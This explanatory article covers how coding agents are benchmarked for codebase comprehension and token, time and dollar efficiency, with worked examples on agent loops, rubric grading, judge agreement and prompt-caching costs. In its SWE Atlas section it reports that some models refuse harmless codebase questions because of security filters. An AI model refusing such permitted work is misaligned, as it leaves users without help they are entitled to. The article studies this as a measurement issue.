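# Measuring codebase comprehension and efficiency together in AI coding agents

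## What is a coding agent, and why measure two things about it?

A coding agent is a language model that works on a codebase, the full set of files behind a piece of software, by calling tools in a loop to search, read, edit and run code. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are two examples. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. A developer describes a task in ordinary English, such as fixing a bug, and the agent works through the files until it has a change to propose.

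Users want the agent to make correct changes, which depends a good deal on how well it understands code that other people wrote. They also care how much time and money the work takes. *Comprehension* here means how well an agent understands an existing codebase, as shown by its answers, the code it finds or the changes it makes. *Efficiency* means how much the agent uses to reach its result, measured in tokens (the units of text that providers charge for), money, time or turns. Large codebases do not fit into a model's input, so the agent has to choose what to read, and that choice affects both comprehension and efficiency.

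### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps Codex follows. The software around the model sends it a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the reply is a tool request, the software runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without a tool request.

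Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives a small example in which a user asks Claude Code to fix the failing tests in one file. The model first runs the tests, and three fail. It then opens the file and its tests. Next, it edits the file and reruns the tests, which pass. Finally, it tells the user that they pass. Anthropic counts this as four turns. Like Anthropic, this reference defines a turn as one reply from the model, including any tool calls in it. OpenAI uses "turn" for everything between a user's message and the final answer, so the two companies' turn counts are not directly comparable.

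The model handles text as tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a short piece of text. Willison's *How coding agents work* shows the phrase "the cat sat on the " becoming six tokens. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens that one call can hold, counting both input and output.

The model itself keeps no memory from one call to the next. If the fourth call is to make use of a file that the agent opened in the second, the software has to send that file again, along with everything else so far. Suppose the fixed opening text is *P* tokens long, the agent makes *n* calls, and call *i* adds *aᵢ* tokens to the conversation. Over the whole job the model receives

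*nP* + (*n* − 1)*a*₁ + (*n* − 2)*a*₂ + … + *aₙ*₋₁

tokens of input. A long file opened at the start travels with every later call, while the same file opened just before the end travels once. If each call adds about the same amount, the total grows with the square of the number of calls.

Two practices reduce this. Providers discount input that exactly repeats the beginning of a recent prompt, because their machines can reuse the earlier computation, so agents add to the end of the conversation and avoid rewriting earlier parts. And when the conversation nears the limit of the context window, many agents replace the older part with a summary. This step, called compaction, frees space but drops detail, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a session may be lost.

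### The scaffold

The scaffold is everything around the model: the prompts, the tools and the control logic. Many authors call it the "harness". A bare version takes little work, and Willison puts a simple tool loop at a few dozen lines of code. Products add much more, and what they add varies. For *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source agents. The number of tools the model can call ranged from zero in Aider, where the user does the navigating, to 37, and the agents had seven different ways of compacting a conversation between them.

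Scaffolds differ widely even in the length of the system prompt and tool definitions they send with every call. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a single tool for running shell commands.

Some scaffolds also let the agent hand a piece of research to a subagent, a second copy of the loop with its own empty context window. In the sample session in Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns 420. This keeps the main conversation short, but the main agent sees only a summary of the code the subagent read.

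### One small task in two styles

Suppose a website logs users out after 30 minutes, and a developer asks the agent to find where the program reads the session timeout and raise the default to 60 minutes.

An agent working quickly searches the codebase for the setting's name, SESSION_TIMEOUT, and finds it in a settings file. It opens the file, changes 30 to 60 and runs the tests. The tests pass, and the agent reports success.

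A more thorough agent starts with the same search and the same file, then keeps reading: the login code, the code that handles each incoming request, and a background job that deletes old sessions. The job reads the same setting, but the search missed it because the job builds the setting's name from two parts. The job also has its own default of 30 minutes. If the agent changed only the settings file, the job would keep deleting sessions after 30 minutes and users would still be logged out, so the agent changes both places.

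The token counts below use typical sizes from Anthropic's sample session: 4,200 for the opening instructions, 600 for search results, 1,100 to 2,400 for each file, 400 for an edit and 1,200 for test output. They leave out the request and the model's short messages and reasoning.

| Call | Quick search | Tokens sent | Broad read | Tokens sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | search for the name | 4,200 | search for the name | 4,200 |
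| 2 | open settings file | 4,800 | open settings file | 4,800 |
| 3 | edit settings file | 5,900 | open login code | 5,900 |
| 4 | run tests | 6,300 | open request handler | 8,300 |
| 5 | final message | 7,500 | open background job | 10,100 |
| 6 | | | edit settings file | 11,700 |
| 7 | | | edit background job | 12,100 |
| 8 | | | run tests | 12,500 |
| 9 | | | final message | 13,700 |
| Total | | 28,700 | | 83,300 |

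The broad read added only 6,200 more tokens of new text to the conversation than the quick search, but the model received 54,600 more tokens of input because the agent resent each extra file with every later call. The gap in cost is smaller because vendors discount repeated text. Liu and Han cite two vendors, one that charges 28.7% of the full price for it and one that charges 3.3%. The broad read's input costs about 2.5 times as much as the quick search's at the first rate and just under twice as much at the second, compared with 2.9 times without a discount.

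The number of tokens an agent uses to understand the same code can vary. If the second agent had requested the last three files in a single turn, which Claude Code allows, it would have read the same code and sent 64,900 tokens, 22% fewer. Reading more code also doesn't always lead to a better change. In a codebase without the awkward background job, both agents would have made the same one-line change, and the thorough agent's extra tokens would only have helped it give a better answer if someone later asked how sessions expire.

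### Benchmarks, attempts and pass rates

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. A task is one problem with defined inputs and a criterion for success. One widely used benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, gives an agent a reported problem from a real Python project and then runs that project's tests. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that a solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking any others.

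An attempt is one try at one task by one agent. Anthropic calls this a "trial", as do Liu and Han. Language models do not produce the same output every time, so an agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Careful benchmarks therefore include several attempts at each task.

The pass rate is the share of tasks an agent completes successfully by the benchmark's criterion. When an agent attempts each task several times, the usual method is to average within each task and then across tasks. If it passes one task three times out of three and another once out of three, its pass rate over the two is 67%. Some benchmarks also give partial credit, so their averages are not strictly pass rates.

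The tests determine whether the pass rate reflects the difference between the two styles. If a test checks the background job, the agent that searched quickly fails the task. Otherwise both agents pass, and the quick one looks better on every number in the table even though its user still has the original problem.

### Why a result belongs to a configuration

A benchmark tests a *configuration*, which is one model with one scaffold and one set of settings. (Liu and Han also count the set of tasks as part of the configuration.) Leaderboards often credit the score to the model alone. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object that comparing two such scores means comparing two systems, and they want leaderboards to require each entry to state its model, scaffold version, environment and dataset version. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026),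 likewise call the model's name an incomplete unit of comparison.

Researchers disagree about how much changing the scaffold affects the pass rate, but its effect on token use can be calculated. Suppose the same model makes the same five calls as in the quick search above, but with the opening texts that Liu and Han measured. With mini-SWE-agent's 800-token text, the job sends 11,700 tokens in all. With Claude Code's 16,600-token text, it sends 90,700, nearly eight times as many. Discounts for repeated text would narrow the difference in cost, and a model given different tools would probably take different steps. Still, any figure for the model's token use on this task would be nearly meaningless unless the scaffold was also reported.

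An agent's performance also depends on its settings. Several models have an effort setting, which controls how much reasoning the model writes out before it acts. Higher effort uses more tokens and is meant to produce better work. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium because long stretches of reasoning made the interface look frozen. In April it added an instruction telling the model to be less wordy. According to Anthropic, that instruction, combined with other prompt changes, hurt coding quality, and the company withdrew it four days later. These were two of the three product changes behind six weeks of user complaints. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the underlying model stayed the same throughout. Tests of the same model in Claude Code on default settings in February and again in mid-March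 would therefore have measured two different configurations under the same name.

### Why two measures

A coding agent can raise its pass rate just by spending more. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) illustrates this with a simple calculation. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then at least one of two independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)². An agent that solves half its tasks on the first attempt would solve three quarters of them if it retried every task that failed its tests. Real attempts are not independent, so the gain would differ, but the score would still rise without the agent understanding the code any better. Spending alone is an even worse measure, because an agent that gives up immediately spends the least.

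Benchmarks increasingly report both comprehension and efficiency. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* publishes cost, tokens and running time per task next to each agent's score, and *LoCoBench-Agent* (2025) scores comprehension and efficiency side by side. When one configuration understands more and spends less, the choice is easy. Often neither is better on both, and a chart of the trade-off, or *frontier*, can show which configurations are worth considering but not which one to choose. A team changing payment code may be willing to pay three times as much to catch a forgotten background job, while a team making ten thousand routine edits may not, particularly if its tests would catch the mistake. If one agent understands more and another spends less, which is better, and how should a benchmark report that?

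## How is an agent's understanding of a codebase scored?

Nobody can observe comprehension directly, so benchmarks score the agent's answers, the code it finds or the changes it makes.

### Answers to questions

The Codebase QnA test in Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* has 124 questions about 11 open-source projects in Go, Python, C and TypeScript. Software engineers wrote the questions as a working developer might ask them, and left them vague on purpose. In one, a user of the load-testing tool k6 sees connection times of exactly zero after the first request and asks whether the timing code is broken. The agent gets a copy of the project that it can run, and reading the code alone is rarely enough.

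For each question the engineers also wrote a rubric, a checklist of facts that a correct answer must contain. For example, an answer to the k6 question must explain that the zeros mean k6 reused an open connection. Scale Labs reports an average of 12.3 items per question, while the benchmark's paper, *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), reports 10.5. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, marks each item as met or not met. The agent passes only if its answer meets every item, and it fails automatically if it changes any of the project's code.

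These are the top entries on the leaderboard, plus one lower down:

| Model | Developer | Scaffold | Pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | Claude Code | 63.17 ± 5.01 |
| Claude Fable 5.1* | Anthropic | Claude Code | 59.95 ± 4.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra* | OpenAI | Codex CLI | 59.14 ± 4.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | Claude Code | 57.26 ± 4.93 |
| GLM 5.2 | Zhipu AI | mini-SWE-agent | 48.12 ± 5.07 |
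| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | mini-SWE-agent | 47.04 ± 5.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol* | OpenAI | Codex CLI | 46.00 ± 5.00 |
| Claude Fable 5* | Anthropic | Claude Code | 39.00 ± 5.00 |

The margins show roughly how far chance could have moved each score. Scale Labs ranks one configuration below another only when its entire range lies below the other's, so the first four share first place. Scores also vary with the scaffold. GPT-5.4 passed 40.8% of the time in Codex CLI and 36.3% in mini-SWE-agent. In July 2026 Scale Labs raised the step limit in mini-SWE-agent from 250 to 500 for newer models, so GLM 5.2 could take more steps than its predecessor GLM 5, which scored 20.5%.

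The asterisks concern refusals. Some models have security filters that block some of the questions, and Scale Labs scores each refusal as zero, reasoning that the questions are harmless and a real user would run into the same refusal. That makes sense for someone choosing a tool, but a refusal doesn't show whether the model understands the code. In a footnote, Scale Labs calls the refusal rate of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "elevated" but doesn't give a number. A model that refused 10% of the questions and passed 39% overall would have passed 43% of those it answered.

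Many rubric items also require evidence from running the software. Raghavendra and colleagues categorized the items that the best configurations failed, and found that 46% of the Claude models' failures were due to missing runtime evidence. In these cases, the agent explained the code when the question required observing the software as it ran. A low score can therefore mean that the agent misread the code or that it did not check its reading by running the software.

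*SWE-QA* (Peng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) scores each answer out of 100 instead of marking it pass or fail. A judge model compares the answer with a reference and gives up to 20 points each for correctness, completeness, relevance, clarity and reasoning. The benchmark has 720 questions about 15 Python projects. To create them, the researchers studied questions that developers had raised in 77,100 GitHub issues, turned the common types into templates, and had a model fill in the templates for each project. Human experts then screened the questions and revised the reference answers.

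Relevance and clarity make up 40% of the total, though they have little to do with knowing the codebase. GPT-5.1 scored 61.4 out of 100 with no access to the code, and 33.1 of those points came from relevance and clarity. When it could explore the code through OpenHands, an open-source scaffold, its points for correctness and completeness rose by 40%, but its clarity score fell and its total rose by only 15%, to 70.8. The total therefore greatly understates the difference between agents that know the code and agents that are only articulate.

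### Can a model grade the answers?

Both benchmarks depend on the judge model, so researchers check it by having people grade some of the same answers. The plain rate of agreement flatters the judge, since two graders who pass most answers will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of answers on which the two graders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each verdict. A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

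*Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, 2026) compares two agent designs on the SWE-QA questions. One searches an index of the code built in advance, and the other sends a subagent to explore the files. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged each answer as a pass (70 points or more), a partial pass (50 to 70) or a fail. Three software engineers then graded 800 of the answers without knowing which system had written them. The judge agreed with the majority of the engineers on 84% of the answers, and their chance-corrected agreement (kappa) was 0.74. Agreement among the engineers was only slightly higher, at 0.81 on a version of kappa for three or more graders.

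The judge's scores differed from the engineers' average by 5.2 points per answer. If those errors were random, they would mostly cancel out over 720 questions, but errors that favour one kind of agent would not, and there are signs of these. Agreement was somewhat lower for the subagent design (0.69) than for the index design (0.78), though the uncertainty ranges overlap. *DeepRepoQA* (2026) gives a clearer sign of a problem, and shows that agreement among models is weak evidence that they are right. Its three model judges ranked a set of systems in exactly the same order, yet the model panel and a panel of three human experts disagreed about which system was better in 11.8% of the pairwise comparisons.

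*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) tested judges on code changes, which can be checked independently by running the tests. It used 35 mini-SWE-agent submissions on 250 SWE-bench Verified issues. With the issue held constant, the judges accepted changes that failed the tests 21 to 26 percentage points more often when they came from the stronger half of the agents than from the weaker half. The same may not hold for written answers, but if it does, benchmarks that rely on judges exaggerate the best agents' lead.

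Judges score answers more consistently when they check for specific facts than when they give an overall score. *RepoProbe* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 500 questions about 50 projects in 15 languages, taken from GitHub Discussions, the forums where developers ask how a project works. Each answer can earn 9 points for up to four specific facts and 1 point for clarity. The same judge graded three models' answers five times with each of two methods, this checklist and overall scores in the style of SWE-QA. The standard deviation between runs was 1.5 to 2.4 points for the checklist and 2.9 to 3.5 for the overall scores. In one case, two runs of overall scoring gave the same answer 50% and 90%, because the judge treated a claim as an error in one run and as useful detail in the other.

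SWE Atlas also uses a checklist. Raghavendra and colleagues found that its judge agreed closely with human graders on 200 item gradings, with a kappa of 0.88. In a separate test, Opus 4.5 marked the same 30 answers five times and gave the same mark every time on 99.2% of the items. But small errors add up when an answer has to meet every item. If a judge wrongly rejected 1% of the items that answers had met, it would fail 11% of perfect answers to 12-item questions.

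### Every item or the average?

A benchmark with a rubric can report the share of answers that meet every item or the average share of items met. Suppose two agents each answer four questions with 12 items apiece:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Items met | Answers meeting every item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 12 | 12 | 5 | 3 | 67% | 50% |
| Agent B | 12 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 92% | 25% |

Agent A scores higher under the all-items rule, and Agent B scores higher on the average. A is the better choice for someone who needs complete answers and can tell when an answer is bad. B would suit a developer who wants a reliable first explanation and will work out the missing details.

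This happens with real agents as well. Yang and colleagues ran 20 models in Claude Code and reported both figures, and the four models with the highest average scores change places:

| Model | Average score (%) | Perfect answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7 | 26.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.1 | 27.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.4 | 24.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.2 | 27.2 |

Sonnet 4.6 ranks fourth by average score and second by perfect answers. The gaps are small for a test of 500 questions, so neither ranking is reliable, but the choice of score affects which company's models appear to understand code better.

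The all-items rule also doesn't show how close a failed answer came. Raghavendra and colleagues describe a question about an email-forwarding service that sometimes sends replies to the wrong user. A full answer needed three observations from the running software. GPT-5.4 made two of them precisely but failed because it never tested the case where no contact matches. Sonnet 4.6 also failed after meeting 67% of the rubric, as did Gemini 3.1 Pro, which only read the code and met 33%.

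Long rubrics make the rule harsher. An agent with an independent 96% chance of meeting each of 12 items would pass only 61% of the questions. Opus 5 could therefore have scored 63% while getting nearly every individual fact right. Its rate per item is probably lower than 96%, because an early mistake tends to make an agent miss several items at once.

The same issue arises when a benchmark uses a cutoff to convert scores into passes. In the study by Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues, the average scores of the two designs running Gemini 3 Flash differed by 30.9 points, while their pass rates differed by 49.6 percentage points with the cutoff at 70. As the cutoff moved between 50 and 90, the gap in pass rates ranged from 27.8 to 63.1 percentage points. The index design had the higher pass rate for every model at every cutoff.

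### Knowledge the agent already had

A model may be able to answer questions about a popular project's code without looking at it, because it read the project, its manual and years of discussion about it during training. *Code-QA-Bench* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measures this by asking each question under three conditions: with no repository, with a copy of the code stripped of all comments and documentation, and with the full repository. The main set has 528 questions about 10 well-known Python projects. An automated check limited the reference answers to facts recoverable from the code. A judge scores each answer for accuracy, completeness and specificity, and the total runs from 0 to 1.

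| Model | No repository | Code only | Code and documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.560 | 0.891 | 0.918 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.442 | 0.892 | 0.899 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.514 | 0.873 | 0.882 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.482 | 0.772 | 0.755 |

The models averaged 0.50 without seeing any code, and access to the code added about 0.36. Documentation added almost nothing on these questions, as Zhang and colleagues intended, but it added 0.071 on another 100 questions that they wrote to depend on it.

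The gain from seeing the code is useful for judging the questions but a poor way to rank the models. DeepSeek gained 0.45 and Opus 0.33, yet their final scores were level because DeepSeek knew less beforehand. Removing the documentation doesn't remove a model's memory of it, so the code-only score still reflects both reading and recall. The scores without a repository are probably somewhat inflated. On the documentation questions, the models earned 3.5 to 4.1 points out of 5 for specificity even with no repository, partly because a confident guess can name a plausible file. Zhang and colleagues used one judge model and no human graders, and Opus 4.6 wrote the reference answers.

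In *SWE-QA-Pro*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) remove questions that models can answer well without seeing the code. They had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer candidate questions about 26 little-known projects without the code. They standardized each model's scores using its mean and standard deviation, averaged them across the models, and dropped the questions with high averages, which left 260. On those, Sonnet 4.5 scored 13 points higher when it could explore the code than when it answered directly. The filter reflects only what those three models knew, and a later model may have seen more of the 26 projects.

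### The code the agent finds

An agent can't understand code it never opens, so some benchmarks check whether it opened the right parts. This needs no judge model, but someone has to decide in advance which code is relevant. In *ContextBench* (2026), developers marked the relevant code for 1,136 issues from 66 projects in eight languages, taking about 40 minutes per issue on average. They started from the accepted fix and traced the functions, classes and data it depends on. To check that they had marked enough, the researchers gave GPT-5 only the marked code and let it try five times to write a fix that passed the tests. A second developer then cut anything unnecessary. The final marked code averages four files and about 460 lines per issue.

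The benchmark records what the agent looks at and compares it with the marked code. Recall is the share of the relevant code that the agent found, and precision is the share of what it found that is relevant:

recall = relevant code found / all relevant code

precision = relevant code found / all code found

F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high.

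In the session-timeout task, the relevant code was the settings file and the background job, since both needed changing. The quick agent opened only the settings file, so its precision was 1, its recall was 0.5 and its F1 was 0.67. The thorough agent opened both files plus the login code and the request handler, so its precision was 0.5, its recall was 1 and its F1 was also 0.67. Only the thorough agent fixed the problem. F1 weights precision and recall equally, but in practice missing a relevant file can break the change, while reading an extra one usually just uses more tokens.

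ContextBench ran GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in mini-SWE-agent on 500 of its issues. Their F1 scores for lines of code were almost the same, at 0.312 and 0.311. GPT-5 found 61% of the relevant lines and fixed 47% of the issues, while Gemini found 31% and fixed 36%. However, a much larger share of what Gemini read was relevant.

An agent also loses precision when it reads a related test or a caller that would help anyone understand the change, because the developers kept the marked code as compact as they could. *ContextBench* warns against treating precision as a strict penalty for extra reading. The marked code comes from one fix, although a check on 82 issues with two valid fixes found that the relevant code was 95% the same for both.

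Better file-finding did not lead to more fixed issues when the researchers kept GPT-5 and changed the scaffold:

| Scaffold | Recall (files) | Precision (files) | F1 (files) | Issues fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 0.682 | 0.709 | 0.634 | 47.2% |
| SWE-agent | 0.726 | 0.537 | 0.544 | 49.0% |
| OpenHands | 0.733 | 0.400 | 0.463 | 49.0% |
| Prometheus | 0.717 | 0.336 | 0.403 | 51.2% |
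| Agentless | 0.609 | 0.352 | 0.390 | 45.2% |

Mini-SWE-agent has by far the best F1 for files but fixes fewer issues than three of the other four agents, so the table shows that F1 for files is a poor predictor of success. It doesn't show that precise reading hurts, because a gap of four points on 500 issues could be chance.

Opening a file is also different from understanding it. Before submitting a fix, each agent had to list the code it had relied on, and the agents often left out relevant code that they had opened earlier. The loss was largest for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2, which also fixed the fewest issues. (*ContextBench* reports a figure called "efficiency" as well, but it measures how early an agent reaches the relevant code and has nothing to do with cost.)

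Every task in ContextBench has something relevant to find. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026) includes 82 cases, out of 427, where the correct response is to return nothing, either because no file is relevant or because the agent has the wrong project. An agent that always returns its best guess could score well on a benchmark without such cases, but it would mislead a developer who asked about a feature that doesn't exist.

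### Changing the code

The most common measure is still whether the agent can change the code so that the tests pass. Of the three, it is the closest to what most users want, and it requires no reference answer or marked files. A correct change usually takes some comprehension, but the pass rate also depends on how well the agent writes code, how it uses its tools and how much the tests check.

Bug reports often contain an error log that names the faulty file, and Yang and colleagues argue that this lets a model find the file without learning how the project fits together. Their benchmark uses open-ended questions to avoid this. In one, a user asks whether a project could add a setting for where it saves its logs. GPT-5.2 planned the setting in detail, but it would not have fixed the user's underlying problem, which was a crash. The program creates a symbolic link, a file that points to another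 file, and Windows doesn't allow this without special permission. The maintainer's solution was to copy the file instead. A test that checked only for the new setting would have passed even though the crash remained. Yang and colleagues call this kind of mistake edit bias, and found it in 10% to 24% of the low-scoring answers from three leading models.

Remembering training data can also help a model on tasks that ask for code changes. Raghavendra and colleagues note that OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores because models may have seen the solutions in training.

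Tests can also miss unfinished work. SWE Atlas has 70 refactoring tasks, in which the agent must reorganise code without changing what it does. Each model would have passed 60% to 80% of them on tests alone. When the judge also checked whether the agent had removed the old code and duplicates, pass rates fell by about 15 to 40 percentage points. Some of the drop comes from poor understanding of where else the old code was used, and some from carelessness by agents that did understand.

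Two agents with similar refactoring scores on SWE Atlas differed widely in how well they answered questions about a codebase. Gemini 3.1 Pro in Google's Gemini CLI passed 33.8% of the refactoring tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code passed 32.2%. On the Codebase QnA questions, Sonnet passed 31.2%, about twice Gemini's 16.0%.

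## How should an agent's efficiency be counted?

Efficiency is easier to observe than comprehension because software can log every token an agent uses, every turn it takes and the time it spends. Choosing which of these to report is harder, because the agent that uses fewer tokens may take more turns or more time. Most benchmarks report one or more of tokens, money, elapsed time and turns.

### What each measure is good for

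Token counts don't depend on prices, so they suit comparisons between scaffolds that use the same model. They are a weaker guide across models, because each model family splits text into tokens differently and providers charge different prices. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models in OpenHands on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, four times each. On average, Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. The gap remained on the 230 tasks that all eight models solved, so it did not come from some models getting further with hard problems. Part of it came from repetition, as about half the file actions of Kimi K2 and the other heavy users were on files they had already opened or edited.

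Token totals also matter to anyone running many agents at once, because OpenAI limits how many tokens a customer can send per minute and counts discounted tokens in full toward that limit.

Dollar cost combines all kinds of tokens into one figure and is usually what a company paying per token cares about, but it changes whenever the provider changes its prices. In October 2026 Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5's discounted rate for repeated input at $0.20 per million tokens. Anthropic has since halved that rate, so an agent doing the same work now costs less.

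Elapsed time matters most to a developer who is waiting for the result. Artificial Analysis times the whole job, including the model's reasoning, its tool calls and the commands it runs, so an agent with a fast model can still be slow if it takes many steps. Time is hard to reproduce because it depends on how busy the provider is and on the machine that runs the tests. Customers can also pay for more speed. Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Opus 5.5 costs twice the standard price, and its batch service, for requests that can wait, costs half. OpenAI also sells the same models at half and double the standard rate. A benchmark that reports only cost would therefore favour the slowest service, even though the agent and its understanding of the code were the same.

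Turns are easy to count, and they help explain why an agent was expensive, because the agent resends the conversation on every turn. But turns alone are a poor measure of efficiency, because an agent may open one short file in a turn or three long ones.

One attempt at a task is too few to judge an agent's efficiency, whatever the measure. In experiments by Bai and colleagues, the most expensive of a model's four attempts at a task typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one attempt used 30 times as many tokens as another.

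### Prompt caching

The discount for repeated text comes from prompt caching. When a model processes a prompt, it calculates intermediate results for each token and uses them to process later tokens and generate its reply. The provider stores these results. If the next prompt begins with exactly the same text, the provider loads them and processes only the new part.

Anthropic's *Prompt caching* explains that the first call in a conversation writes its whole prompt to the cache, and each later call reads the cached text back and writes only what has been added since the previous call. Writing usually costs 1.25 times the normal input price. Reading usually costs a tenth of the normal price, and less on some recent models (a twentieth on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2). OpenAI calculates that, at the usual rates, sending the same text ten times costs 2.15 times its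 normal price with caching, compared with ten times without.

If the scaffold puts the current time at the top of the prompt or changes a tool's description halfway through a job, the provider must reprocess everything after the change. Compaction has the same effect on the next call, though the shorter conversation may still save money overall.

Stored results also expire, by default after five minutes at Anthropic and after at least 30 minutes on recent OpenAI models. Each use restarts that period. A slow test suite can therefore raise the bill for tokens. Suppose an agent has a 100,000-token conversation with an Anthropic model that charges $3 per million input tokens. Reading the conversation from the cache costs 3 cents. If the agent runs a test suite that takes six minutes, the default cache expires, and writing the conversation to the cache again costs 37.5 cents.

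*Don't Break the Cache* (2026) measured the effect of caching on long agent tasks with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Caching cut costs by 41% to 80% and the wait for the first token of a reply by 13% to 31%. Caching everything sometimes made replies slower, and leaving tool results that change from one session to the next out of the cache gave steadier gains.

### The cost formula

Since providers charge different prices for different kinds of tokens, a cost calculation has to separate them. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, use this formula:

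*C* = (*I* − *R* − *W*)*p*ᵢ + *R p*ᵣ + *W p*_w + *O p*ₒ

- *C* is the cost.
- *I* is the total number of input tokens, including those read from or written to the cache.
- *R* is the number of input tokens read from the cache.
- *W* is the number of input tokens written to the cache.
- *O* is the number of output tokens, meaning those the model generates.
- *p*ᵢ, *p*ᵣ, *p*_w and *p*ₒ are the prices per token of ordinary input, cache reads, cache writes and output.

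The term *I* − *R* − *W* is the number of input tokens neither read from nor written to the cache. Suppose an agent sends 1,000,000 input tokens, of which 900,000 are cache reads and 50,000 are cache writes, and generates 10,000 output tokens. The prices below are illustrative but match Anthropic's prices for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Kind of token | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
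| Ordinary input | 50,000 | $3.00 | $0.1500 |
| Cache reads | 900,000 | $0.30 | $0.2700 |
| Cache writes | 50,000 | $3.75 | $0.1875 |
| Output | 10,000 | $15.00 | $0.1500 |
| Total | 1,010,000 | | $0.7575 |

The job costs about $0.76. It would cost $3.15, over four times as much, if all the input were charged at the ordinary price. The total number of tokens is a poor guide to cost because output is 1% of the tokens and 20% of the cost, while cache reads are 89% of the tokens and 36% of the cost.

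List prices alone can also mislead. Claude Fable 5.2 costs 2.7 times as much as Sonnet 4.5 for ordinary input and output, but its cache reads are cheaper, so the same tokens would cost $1.48 on Fable 5.2, slightly less than twice as much as on Sonnet 4.5.

The most common mistake is misreading "input tokens". OpenAI's figure includes cache reads and writes, which the formula subtracts, while Anthropic's already excludes them. Treating the total of 1,000,000 as ordinary input and then adding the cache charges would wrongly give $3.61. Using Anthropic's figure of 50,000 as *I* in the formula would give a negative cost.

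### Errors in published costs

To check how often mistakes like these get published, Srinivasan and Menzies used token logs to recalculate the cost of 333 runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent test results. The median ratio of published to recalculated cost was 1.00, but about one run in twenty was off by a factor of five or more, and the worst was off by a factor of 11.7.

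The largest errors involved caching. In two runs of Anthropic models, the leaderboard's software appears to have counted cached tokens twice. It published a cost of $489.29 for one run, where the recalculation gives $41.76. For the other it published $1,789.67, which is 9.9 times the recalculated $180.13. The same configuration had also run about five hours before that second run, and its recalculated cost was similar, but its published cost was very different.

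Old prices caused another group of discrepancies. In 16 runs of OpenAI's o3, the published costs used prices of $10 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The current prices are $2 and $8, so the published figures are five times too high for anyone choosing a model today. They may have been accurate when the runs took place, but some later runs mistakenly used the old prices after OpenAI had cut them.

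The recalculated costs are estimates, because the token logs were missing for 42 runs and Srinivasan and Menzies had to assume some of the prices for cached text. The costs also cover only tokens, not the machines that run the code, paid tools such as web search, or the time people spend reviewing the result. Still, a leaderboard that published its token counts by type and the date of its prices would let anyone repeat the check.

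### Fewer tokens, higher cost

Several tools are claimed to make coding agents cheaper by shortening what the model reads. Weinberger and Hozez (2026) tested this claim in *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* by running Claude Code on 103 tasks from seven codebases, without any such tool and with each of three.

RTK intercepts the agent's shell commands and shortens their output using fixed rules. RTK-ML, an experimental extension, also ranks search results by relevance and passes on a condensed list. Headroom sits between the agent and the provider and rewrites the agent's requests.

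The experiment used Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 at various effort settings. For each combination of task, model and effort, all four set-ups started from identical copies of the code and ran in random order, so differences between tasks could not favour any one set-up. The researchers made 2,908 runs and analysed 2,848, or 712 per set-up.

| Set-up | Change in tool output | Turns per run | Tasks passed | Change in cost (95% interval) |
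|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code alone | | 4.46 | 96.2% | |
| With RTK | −1.3% | 4.32 | 96.4% | −2.7% (−5.6 to −0.1) |
| With RTK-ML | −38.4% | 4.69 | 97.5% | +6.8% (+2.8 to +11.3) |
| With Headroom | not observable | 4.20 | 97.8% | +48.4% (+42.3 to +55.0) |

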